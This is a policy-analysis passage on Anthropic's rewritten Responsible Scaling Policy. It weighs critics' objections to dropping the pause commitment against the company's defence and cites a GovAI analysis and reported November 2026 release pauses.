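Critics of Anthropic's rewrite see it as a broken promise, because companies invented these frameworks partly to bind themselves in advance. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and had helped develop the original idea with METR in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he lists among the first goals creating "forcing functions" that would make developers work urgently on safety. A company that may not train a model until it has certain protections has a strong reason to build them quickly, but it loses much of that pressure if it can change the rule when the protections are late.

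The critics also object to how much Anthropic now decides for itself. Williams and Freund point out in their GovAI analysis that it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They worry that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would also have been credible evidence that a developer believed its own warnings, because pausing requires a sacrifice. Governments would be much less influenced by a developer that called the risk unacceptable in a report announcing a release.

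Anthropic replies that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose the ability to do safety research. It also concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". The timing counts in the company's favor, because it gave its reason before rivals forced a choice, but it also gave up the promise based on a forecast.

Another part of the defence is that the old rules discouraged honesty. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for rivals, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third. Their first reaction was negative, but they came to value the new reports and the public list of safety goals, and they thought an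 actual pause had been unlikely anyway.

The argument from honesty is good, but it supports explaining the limits of the promise to pause more than removing the promise. Anthropic could have kept the pause as its default and required its board to publish a reason each time the company went ahead without adequate safeguards. Releasing a dangerous model would then have required a visible exception to a rule. Under the current policy, except in the situations covered by the appendix, the company can release such a model by publishing a report that weighs the model's benefits against its risks. Williams and Freund also argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic must, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

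Both sides could cite events in November 2026. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, so the rewritten rules may have some force. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) then reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its promise to pause.

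In November Anthropic was willing to hold a model back, though its own policy did not require it. This counts against the fear that the company would never stop once its promise to do so was gone. Since version 3.1 the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in cases its commitments don't cover. But outsiders can't enforce a voluntary pause, and Anthropic can end one when it likes. The company's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

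Developers could settle many of these disputes with little effort by publishing their verdicts under both the old and new wording for the first few models after a revision. Anthropic could state whether its current models would have crossed AI R&D-4, and OpenAI could apply the next version of its framework to Astra. If both versions gave the same answers, the change was a clarification in practice. If the old version would have required more, the company would have to justify the difference for a specific model.
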